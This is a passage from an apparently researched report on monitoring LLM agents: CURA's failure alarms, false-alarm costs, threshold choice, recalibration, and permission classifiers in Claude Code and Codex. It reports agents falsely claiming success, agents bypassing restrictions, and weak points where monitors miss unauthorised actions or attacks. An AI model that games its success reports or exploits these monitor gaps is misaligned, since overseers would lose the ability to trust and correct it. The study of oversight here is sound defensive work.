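These results come from the same successful runs that Kumar and colleagues used to choose the thresholds. In a stricter test, they randomly split the successful runs into fitting, calibration and test sets, and repeated this 200 times. On the test sets, the average false-alarm rates were 1.9%, 5.6% and 14.0%, and recall fell slightly to 24%, 41% and 56%. The false-alarm rate exceeded its limit in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the repetitions. The last figure is slightly above the method's 5% tolerance, but a small test set can exceed the limit by chance even if the true rate is within it.

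The successes seem to include 20 impossible tasks that the gate correctly refused during the first step. These runs are too short to trigger an alarm, so excluding them would raise the false-alarm rate at the 10% limit from 6.6% to about 7.0%.

### Comparison with token and step counts

Kumar and colleagues compared CURA with two simpler alarms calibrated the same way. One is a CUSUM of output tokens alone, and the other fires when a run reaches a set number of steps. The table shows how many of the 71 failures each alarm caught.

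| Alarm | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURA | 20 | 30 | 43 |
| Output tokens alone | 19 | 24 | 27 |
| Step count | 13 (at step 74) | 24 (at step 40) | 33 (at step 26) |

The three alarms flagged nearly the same number of successful runs at each limit, so the comparison is fair. CURA caught six more failures at the 10% limit, which could be chance. Its advantage is clearer at the 20% limit, but more than half of its alarms there were false. The paper's main comparison uses CURA's lower recall on the test sets, which puts the token alarm slightly ahead at the 5% limit (27% against 24%).

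Over whole runs, CURA was not significantly better than a token count. A logistic regression on eight signals had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.802 for total output tokens (p = 0.101). When Kumar and colleagues repeated signal selection and all training within each cross-validation fold, the combined score's AUROC fell to 0.802, the same as the token count's. Screen surprise was the only signal that significantly improved on those added before it (p = 0.043), and using all 14 available signals lowered the AUROC to 0.811.

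Task difficulty could explain much of this performance, because the agent attempted each task only once. A score based on measures of the gate's work, such as how long it took and how much it wrote, had an AUROC of 0.688 before the executor acted. Adding the planner's work raised it to 0.736, and adding the first 15 steps of execution raised it to 0.809. At least the signal present before execution must reflect the task, or how the gate and planner handled it, rather than errors during execution. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports that a predictor based on length had an AUROC of only about 0.50 when it compared attempts at the same coding task. Repeated attempts at the OSWorld tasks would show whether CURA does better.

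### Acting on the alarms

Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks in two ways, leaving out one they used as a case study. In the first, Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, replaced the planner from the start. In the second, the original agent tried again, and Opus 5 helped only if CURA's total crossed the threshold for the 20% limit. Opus 5 then read the task, the plan, the latest steps and the current screenshot, and either wrote a short correction or made the agent plan again. It could intervene at most twice per run.

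Each approach recovered 23 of the 70 failures, and 17 of those tasks were the same. The alarm brought in Opus 5 in 38 of the 70 reruns. This help recovered six tasks that the new planner had not, perhaps because it responded to problems that appeared during execution.

An agent can also succeed on a second attempt without help. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary variation between attempts could explain 13 of the recoveries in each set. They did not run a control in which Opus 5 intervened at random moments in the same number of runs, so the experiment can't show whether the alarm went off in the right runs or at the right time.

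*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) ran a control of this kind with a small agent that answered factual questions. A trained critic predicted failure on unseen tasks with an overall AUROC of 0.936. Whenever it predicted failure, the software undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. The agent succeeded on 57.0% of questions with no intervention, 51.0% with the critic, and 49.0% with random interventions at the same rate. These results show that an accurate alarm doesn't ensure a useful intervention, though CURA's interventions may do less harm because Opus 5's advice is more informative than undoing an action.

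Interventions can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. At the 20% limit, CURA flagged 46 of the original successes. When Kumar and colleagues reran these tasks with alarm-triggered help, 38 succeeded again and eight failed, two of them without any intervention. Combining the results raises the number of solved tasks from 290 to 305 (290 + 23 − 8), or from 80.3% to 84.5%.

This total probably overstates the benefit. Kumar and colleagues reran all the failures except the case study, whether or not the alarm had fired, but reran only the successes it had flagged. The reruns could therefore fix failures that the alarm had missed, without risking the successes it hadn't flagged. An operator couldn't choose reruns this way without knowing the outcomes.

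Stopping the agent at every alarm, with a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, saved 28.3% of output tokens but reduced the share of tasks fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. The whole loss comes from false alarms, since stopping a failing run can't make its outcome worse. With a threshold that flags 2% of successful runs, stopping saved 17.7% of tokens and reduced the share fully solved only to 78.7%. Kumar and colleagues chose both thresholds from the same runs they tested them on, so neither is guaranteed to perform as well on new runs.

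Operators can instead use the whole-run score to choose which finished runs a person should review. The 20% of runs scored as riskiest contained 52% of the failures, and the agent had fully solved 88.2% of the remaining tasks. Reviewing finished runs avoids interrupting the agent, but it comes too late to prevent harm done during the run.

### Quick failures and wrong beliefs

CURA's recall varied greatly between applications. The table shows results at the 10% limit.

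| Type of task | Failures | Caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several applications | 28 | 17 (61%) | 7 of 65 |
| Spreadsheets | 10 | 3 (30%) | 3 of 37 |
| Web browser | 9 | 2 (22%) | 1 of 37 |
| Presentations | 7 | 2 (29%) | 3 of 40 |
| Image editor | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 of 20 |
| Text documents | 3 | 0 | 2 of 20 |
| Operating system | 3 | 1 (33%) | 0 of 21 |
| Media player | 2 | 0 | 1 of 15 |
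| Email | 2 | 2 (100%) | 1 of 13 |
| Code editor | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 of 22 |

More than half of the failures that CURA caught were on tasks involving several applications. On all other tasks, it caught 13 of 43 failures, or 30%. Most rows contain too few failures to estimate recall reliably, especially the two with a recall of zero.

The failures CURA missed usually ended quickly, with little repetition and a confident but false claim of success. The invented run fits this pattern, so CURA would probably miss it too.

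Catching such failures requires a check when the agent claims success. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAA-GUI*, built one into another agent and tested it on the same 361 tasks. The agent keeps a list of conditions that must be visible on screen when the task is complete. It can stop only when it finds evidence for all of them and a separate model call agrees. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent succeeded on 71.67% of tasks with the check and 68.81% without it. Some conditions, such as the contents of a saved file, are not visible on screen, so *VeriCUA* (2026) trains verifiers that interact with the desktop after the run to gather more evidence.

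A wrong belief can also lead to failure without any unusual behaviour. In the case study, the agent editing a document carried out its plan correctly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When Kumar and colleagues gave the same executor the correct content, it scored 0.99 in 32 steps. They found no behavioural irregularity that distinguished the two runs, so a monitor would have to examine the plan, for instance by checking which planned edits have evidence behind them.

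### Changing the model or the agent

Kumar and colleagues applied the existing monitor, without recalibration, to runs in which Claude Opus 5 had replaced the planner. The monitor's AUROC fell to 0.717 and its false-alarm rate tripled. These runs appear to be reruns of tasks that the original agent had failed. If so, the tasks were also harder, and the test can't separate the effect of harder tasks from that of the new planner. Either way, an operator would have to recalibrate the threshold on new successful runs.

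The combination of signals also failed to transfer to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, even after Kumar and colleagues retrained the combination for that agent. Run length and tokens together had an AUROC of 0.784, and adding the deviation and surprise signals lowered it to 0.768. One possible reason is that there were only 113 successful runs for learning the agent's normal behaviour.

The two agents also failed in different ways. The small agent tended to loop, so repeated actions and identical consecutive thoughts were among the best signals of its failures. For the main agent, these were much weaker signals than the amount of text it wrote. Anyone using CURA with another agent would therefore have to choose the signals again, not just adjust the threshold.

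### Signals that did not work

Kumar and colleagues also report the signals they tried without success:

- Token log-probabilities did not predict failure beyond what run length already showed. On the small agent, the best log-probability measure separated true from false success claims with an AUROC of 0.687, lower than several purely behavioural signals.
- A language model that judged from a single screenshot whether the screen violated expectations did no better than chance (0.497).
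- Adding text embeddings of the reasoning to other features reduced the AUROC from 0.748 to 0.738, probably because 71 failures were too few to train on.
- Training on estimated labels for individual steps worked less well than combining signals over the whole run.
- A rule for repeated sequences of three actions agreed with human reviewers on 12 of 15 long runs. It mistook repetitive work, such as formatting table cells one by one, for a loop, and missed agents that kept switching between different wrong approaches.

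The paper also lists the number of Escape key presses as uninformative, with an AUROC of about 0.5. This conflicts with the AUROC of 0.603 it gives for the rate of Escape presses, a signal it keeps in the whole-run score.

Screenshots may have given a poor result because they are more useful for checking a specific claim at the end of a run than for finding something unexpected in the middle of one. In *RUIBench*, a check that used only the final images the agent had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false success claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

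Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict which failures a better planner would fix. The behavioural signals had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.59, close to chance. When CURA raises an alarm, an operator therefore still has to find out what went wrong before choosing a remedy.

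## What false alarms cost in deployment and how thresholds are kept valid

CURA's alarms were right about half the time or more, partly because its agent failed on one task in five. If failures were much rarer, most of its alarms would be false, and people might stop taking any of them seriously. An operator therefore has to consider the harm false alarms can do when choosing a threshold, and check that the threshold still works when the agent or its tasks change.

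### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and 100 of them go badly wrong. A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% raises 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so its precision is 7.4%. At ten minutes per alarm, human review takes about 180 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 22 people.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Review hours per day |
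|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% | 180 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% | 183 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% | 30 |
| 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 10 | 89% | 15 |

Perfect recall would barely improve precision, while a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate would raise it to 44%.

This argument comes from research on intrusion detection, which looks for attackers in computer activity logs. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. A detector that caught all 20 of those records would still need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct. Axelsson believed that the security officer would then learn to ignore all alarms,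 even with enough time to investigate them. He based the calculation on assumed figures and did not test how officers behave.

### How people respond to frequent prompts

Permission prompts, which ask the user of a coding agent to approve a command before it runs, provide some evidence about the effects of false alarms. They resemble false alarms because nearly all of the commands are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

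The study also tested auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its success did not depend on session length. The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier would have allowed.

Testers probably took less care than they would with their own files, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. A monitor's alert might get more attention than a routine prompt, since it gives a reason for concern. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people still examine some requests, although plans may give them more to disagree with.

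Users also turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### Published rates for deployed agents

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode's check on the agent's actions wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. If errors were independent, a session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block of any kind.

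OpenAI has a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works in a restricted environment, and a separate agent reviews any action that needs to go beyond it. In a sample of internal traffic from March 2026, OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions it reviewed and that 99.93% of all actions went ahead, which implies that about 8% of actions needed a review. OpenAI also reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

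Only Anthropic's 0.4% is a false-alarm rate. The other figures count correct and wrongful blocks together, so they show how often the checks interrupt an agent but not how often those interruptions are justified.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

An alarm is worthwhile if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the likely cost of responding:

p × s × M > R + (1 − p) × I

Here p is the probability that the run is failing, M is the cost of a missed failure, and s is the share of that cost that a response can still prevent. R is the cost of a review, and I is the cost of interrupting a run that was going well. Solving for p gives the lowest probability of failure at which to raise an alarm:

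p > (R + I) ÷ (s × M + I)

Suppose a missed failure costs $500, responding to an alarm prevents half of that loss, each review costs $10, and interrupting the agent for a false alarm costs $5. Alarms then break even at a precision of 15 ÷ 255 = 5.9%. The monitor in the example has a precision of 7.4%, so its alarms are worthwhile on average, but a stricter threshold can still save more.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Loss prevented per day | Cost of alarms per day | Net saving per day |
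|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.2% | $15,000 | $3,600 | $11,400 |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | $20,000 | $15,800 | $4,200 |
| Loose | 90% | 5% | $22,500 | $75,800 | −$53,300 |

Moving from the strict to the medium threshold adds 819 alarms, and only 20 of them (2.4%) are correct. That is below the 5.9% limit, so the extra alarms cost more than they save. If a missed failure cost $20,000, the limit would be 0.15% and the loose threshold would be the best of the three.

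An operator can do this calculation on past runs, but must first adjust the numbers to the failure rate in deployment. On a test set where half the runs fail, the medium threshold would have a precision of 99%.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. An agent's monitor can trigger different responses depending on how strong the evidence is and whether someone could undo the agent's next action.

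| Response | When it is suitable | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | Weak evidence, and the next action is easy to undo | Almost none |
| Run a second automatic check | Weak evidence, and the next action is hard to undo | A model call and a short delay |
| Pause the agent | Stronger evidence, and waiting is safe | Lost time |
| Ask a person to review | The automatic checks can't settle the matter | Lost time and the reviewer's attention |
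| Stop the run | Strong evidence, or serious harm is likely before anyone can review it | Possibly the whole run |

In the invented run, the drop in confidence at step 4 would only merit a log entry, because the agent's next action is an edit that is easy to undo. At step 8, the agent says it is done with one requirement unchecked. The software could hold back the change and tell the agent to run the full test suite, so a false alarm would waste a few minutes.

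**Reversibility** already determines which actions Claude Code's auto mode checks. File reads skip the check. Edits to files inside the project also skip it, because the user can review them through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

A second check can remove most false alarms before they reach anyone. Auto mode's classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. It then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged.

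| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check followed by careful check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, the careful check would raise precision from about 1% to about 17%, but the system misses more dangerous actions as a result. Its measured miss rate, also 17%, comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to.

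**Blocking one action** disrupts a task less than stopping the run. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software calls in a person, or ends the run if nobody is available. With OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

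These counters combine several weak signals into a stronger one. With a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a harmless session would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average. Three false blocks in a row are more likely than if the classifier's errors were independent, because an agent often retries something similar and the classifier may repeat its mistake.

Pausing an agent gives a person time to decide whether an alarm is false. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that checks an agent's whole run for signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

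OpenAI halts a flagged process unless its teams can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This is a safe default for a small number of high-risk processes. In the example with 1,079 alarms a day, though, about 45 would arrive every hour, and keeping up would take seven or eight reviewers on duty at all times. With fewer reviewers, many good runs would stop because nobody had checked them in time.

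Stopping an agent can be unsafe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. It can also be unsafe to stop a software agent halfway through moving a database, when the old copy is gone and the new one is incomplete. The monitor should then let the agent reach a safe stopping point or restore the earlier state.

### Whether acting on alarms beats never intervening

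A monitor can predict failure well and still make outcomes worse overall. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this with simulated robot arms controlled by two AI models. They saved the simulation's state at regular points, then restarted from each one to compare what happened when the robot continued and when it made a scripted recovery movement instead. Across 1,562 attempts, 262 of which failed, they simulated 128,340 continuations from these saved states.

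Many failures were hard to rescue. In the main test of one model, only 14 of 66 failed attempts contained a point from which continuing had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. Adding the recovery movement as an option raised the number to 34. But in two tests with extra noise in the robot's movements, fewer failures were rescuable with the recovery movement than by continuing (43 versus 50 in one test and 41 versus 51 in the other).

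They then calculated whether it pays to stop the robot at an alarm and start again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. The highest false-alarm rate at which stopping breaks even is

(failure rate ÷ success rate) × recall × (saving per caught failure ÷ cost per false alarm)

For a monitor that raised an alarm when the robot stopped making progress, the calculation for 1,000 attempts is as follows:

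1. About 137 attempts fail, and the monitor catches 121 of them.
2. It catches them at step 133 of 220 on average. Stopping there saves 87 steps, worth 0.09 resets, so the total saving is about 10.8 resets.
3. Each false alarm costs 1.24 resets, because the robot has to start again on a task it would have completed.
4. The saving therefore covers about 9 false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, or 1.01%.

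The monitor's threshold was meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms raised the average number of resets per completed task from 0.30 to 0.38. In the main tests, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%.

The monitors did better on the usual measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no monitor clearly cost less than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. Monitors beat random alarms in 5 of 15 comparisons, but this is weak evidence that they work, because a monitor with its score deliberately reversed beat random alarms in all four of its tests. Using the recovery movement instead of a reset reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but did not make any monitor clearly worthwhile in the main tests. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal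 and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight configurations raised no alarms.

Alarms did better where failures were common. In the noisier tests, one monitor reduced costs in three of six evaluations, and it reduced them most where 34% of attempts failed.

### What carries over to language-model agents

RESCUE's method applies to LLM agents better than its numbers do. Every failure in RESCUE was a robot running out of time, so stopping early saved only time. If a failing agent could delete customer data, stopping it early would prevent far more harm, and the operator could accept many more false alarms. A software agent may also be easier to restart than a robot, unless it has already done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

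For a coding agent, an operator can count the steps a monitor saves and wastes. Suppose successful runs take 25 steps, failed runs take 60, and 20% of runs fail. The monitor catches half of the failures at step 40, saving 20 steps each time. A false alarm at step 15 restarts the task, and the new attempt takes 40 steps on average, including any retries after failures. The task then takes 55 steps instead of 25, so the false alarm adds 30. The monitor breaks even if it stops (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.5 × (20 ÷ 30) = 8.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. If only 5% of runs failed, a new attempt would average about 28 steps, and the break-even rate would be 2.9%.

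This assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as any other run. If the agent failed because the task was too hard, the restart will probably fail too.

An intervention can also change whether a run succeeds. Vasudev and colleagues, whose accurate critic made an agent less successful, give a simple rule for this in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026). Let r be the share of failing runs that the monitor and its intervention rescue, and d the share of successful runs that they spoil. If a share p of runs would fail without intervention, the gain is p × r and the loss is (1 − p) × d. Intervening helps only if

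p > d ÷ (r + d)

In the example with 100,000 runs, suppose the intervention rescues half of the failures the monitor catches and spoils one in ten of the good runs it interrupts. Then r is 40% and d is 0.1%, so the failure rate would have to exceed 0.25% for the intervention to rescue more runs than it spoils. The failure rate is only 0.1%, so the company would rescue 40 runs a day and spoil 100. The intervention could still be worthwhile if the failures it prevents are much more serious than the ones it causes.

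The paper recommends measuring r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention. This works only if failures are common, because at a failure rate of 0.1%, a pilot of 100 tasks has a 90% chance of containing none. If d is greater than r, the paper advises running the task more than once and choosing the better result.

### What makes a threshold invalid

A threshold reflects the model, instructions, tools and tasks used in the calibration runs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against assuming that evidence about one configuration still holds after a material change.

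A new model can behave differently from the one it replaces even when it works just as well. CURA's false-alarm rate tripled after its developers replaced the agent's planner. A model that writes shorter reasoning will also produce fewer hedges and self-corrections for a monitor to count.

New instructions can also make a threshold outdated. GPT-5.2 wrote far more tests when told to, without solving more issues, so a limit based on its earlier test count would no longer have been suitable.

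A change to the tools undermined a rule-based monitor from April 2026, described in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*. The monitor withholds an agent's answer after the agent's second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers and reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced that share to 37.1%, so most of the improvement came from giving fewer answers.

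The rule about tool errors was the useful one. Of the answers it withheld, 85% would have been wrong, compared with 24% for the rule about numbers. Many of those tool errors occurred because the software around the agent gave it the names of the tools but not their schemas, which specify the arguments each tool accepts. The agent had to guess the argument names, and it wrote "duration" where a tool expected "duration_minutes".

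In a later test, the software gave the agent the schemas, which nearly doubled the agent's accuracy, from 28.2% to 54.5%, but made the monitor worse. Most of the malformed calls disappeared, so the rule about tool errors fired on only 2.7% of runs. The monitor then relied mainly on the inaccurate rule about numbers and did worse than withholding answers at random.

The monitor may never have been useful. The original results came from comparing answers with reference texts that often described the task without giving the correct answer. Rescoring the GPT-4o-mini runs with a program that checked the tool results showed that 100 of the 186 withheld answers would have been wrong. Withholding the same number at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. The revised paper withdraws its earlier claim that the monitor reduces errors on every model that calls tools.

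A different mix of tasks can change the false-alarm rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of successful runs on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. If hard tasks make up 21% of successful runs, the overall rate is 5%. If their share rises to 50%, the rate rises to 10.5%.

**Changes to the monitor** also require new tests. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that auto mode had missed, Anthropic strengthened the classifier. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

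### Recalibrating by task type

If each type of task has its own threshold, a change in the mix of tasks doesn't affect the false-alarm rate within each type. However, separate thresholds require more data. If one threshold needs at least 59 successful runs, ten task types need at least 590. Until a rare type has enough runs, an operator can use a shared threshold for it and a less disruptive response to its alarms.

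After a change to the agent, the operator can let the monitor log alerts without acting on them while it collects new calibration runs. If the agent could cause serious harm during that time, people or fixed rules have to guard against it.

### Tracking false alarms over a rolling window

Between recalibrations, an operator can track the false-alarm rate over the most recent runs. Suppose the intended rate is 1% and the window covers the last 2,000 successful runs. The expected number of false alarms is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. A count of 34 or more is over three standard deviations above the expected number, so it would be a strong sign that the rate has risen. If the rate doubled to 2%, the count would reach 34 about 85% of the time. With 200 runs, the same rule would require 7 false alarms, and a doubled rate would produce at least that many only about 11% of the time.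 A larger window is more reliable but takes longer to respond to a change.

A sudden fall in alarms also needs investigation. An operator who watched only for a rise in alarms would have missed the problem when the April monitor's best rule almost stopped firing.

These counts depend on the reviewers' judgement. If reviewers recognised only 13.6% of real problems, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, they would confirm 11 of the 80 correct alarms in the example and dismiss the other 69. The monitor's precision would appear to be 1% instead of 7.4%, and the operator might raise the threshold because of the reviewers' mistakes. Planting a few known failures among the alarms would show how many the reviewers catch.

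### Missing outcomes of stopped runs

When an alarm stops a run, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded. Leaving stopped runs out of the next calibration set, or counting them all as failures, makes the monitor more sensitive with each recalibration. Suppose the first threshold stops 5% of runs that would have succeeded. The remaining successful runs all score below that threshold, so if the operator recalibrates on them alone, a new threshold that flags 5% of them will flag 9.75% of all runs that would succeed. After another round, the figure is 14.3%, even though the agent and its tasks haven't changed.

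One solution is to let a random sample of flagged runs continue. If one in ten continues, each counts as ten when the operator estimates the false-alarm rate. In the example, about 108 flagged runs would continue each day, and about 8 of them would be real failures. This is acceptable only if the agent can't do anything irreversible, so for riskier tasks the operator could continue the run in an isolated copy of its environment. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues reproduced a robot's movements exactly in 3,000 of 3,000 replays from saved states. An agent that depends on live websites or other people is harder to replay, because they may respond differently the second time.

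Missed failures are harder to count because they trigger no alarm. In the example, the monitor misses 20 failures among 98,921 unflagged runs. A person reviewing unflagged runs at random would find about one failure in every 4,900 runs, which would take roughly 820 hours. Users' complaints and later damage reveal some missed failures. Operators can also estimate recall by running the monitor on recordings with known failures, but only for the kinds of failure they thought to include.
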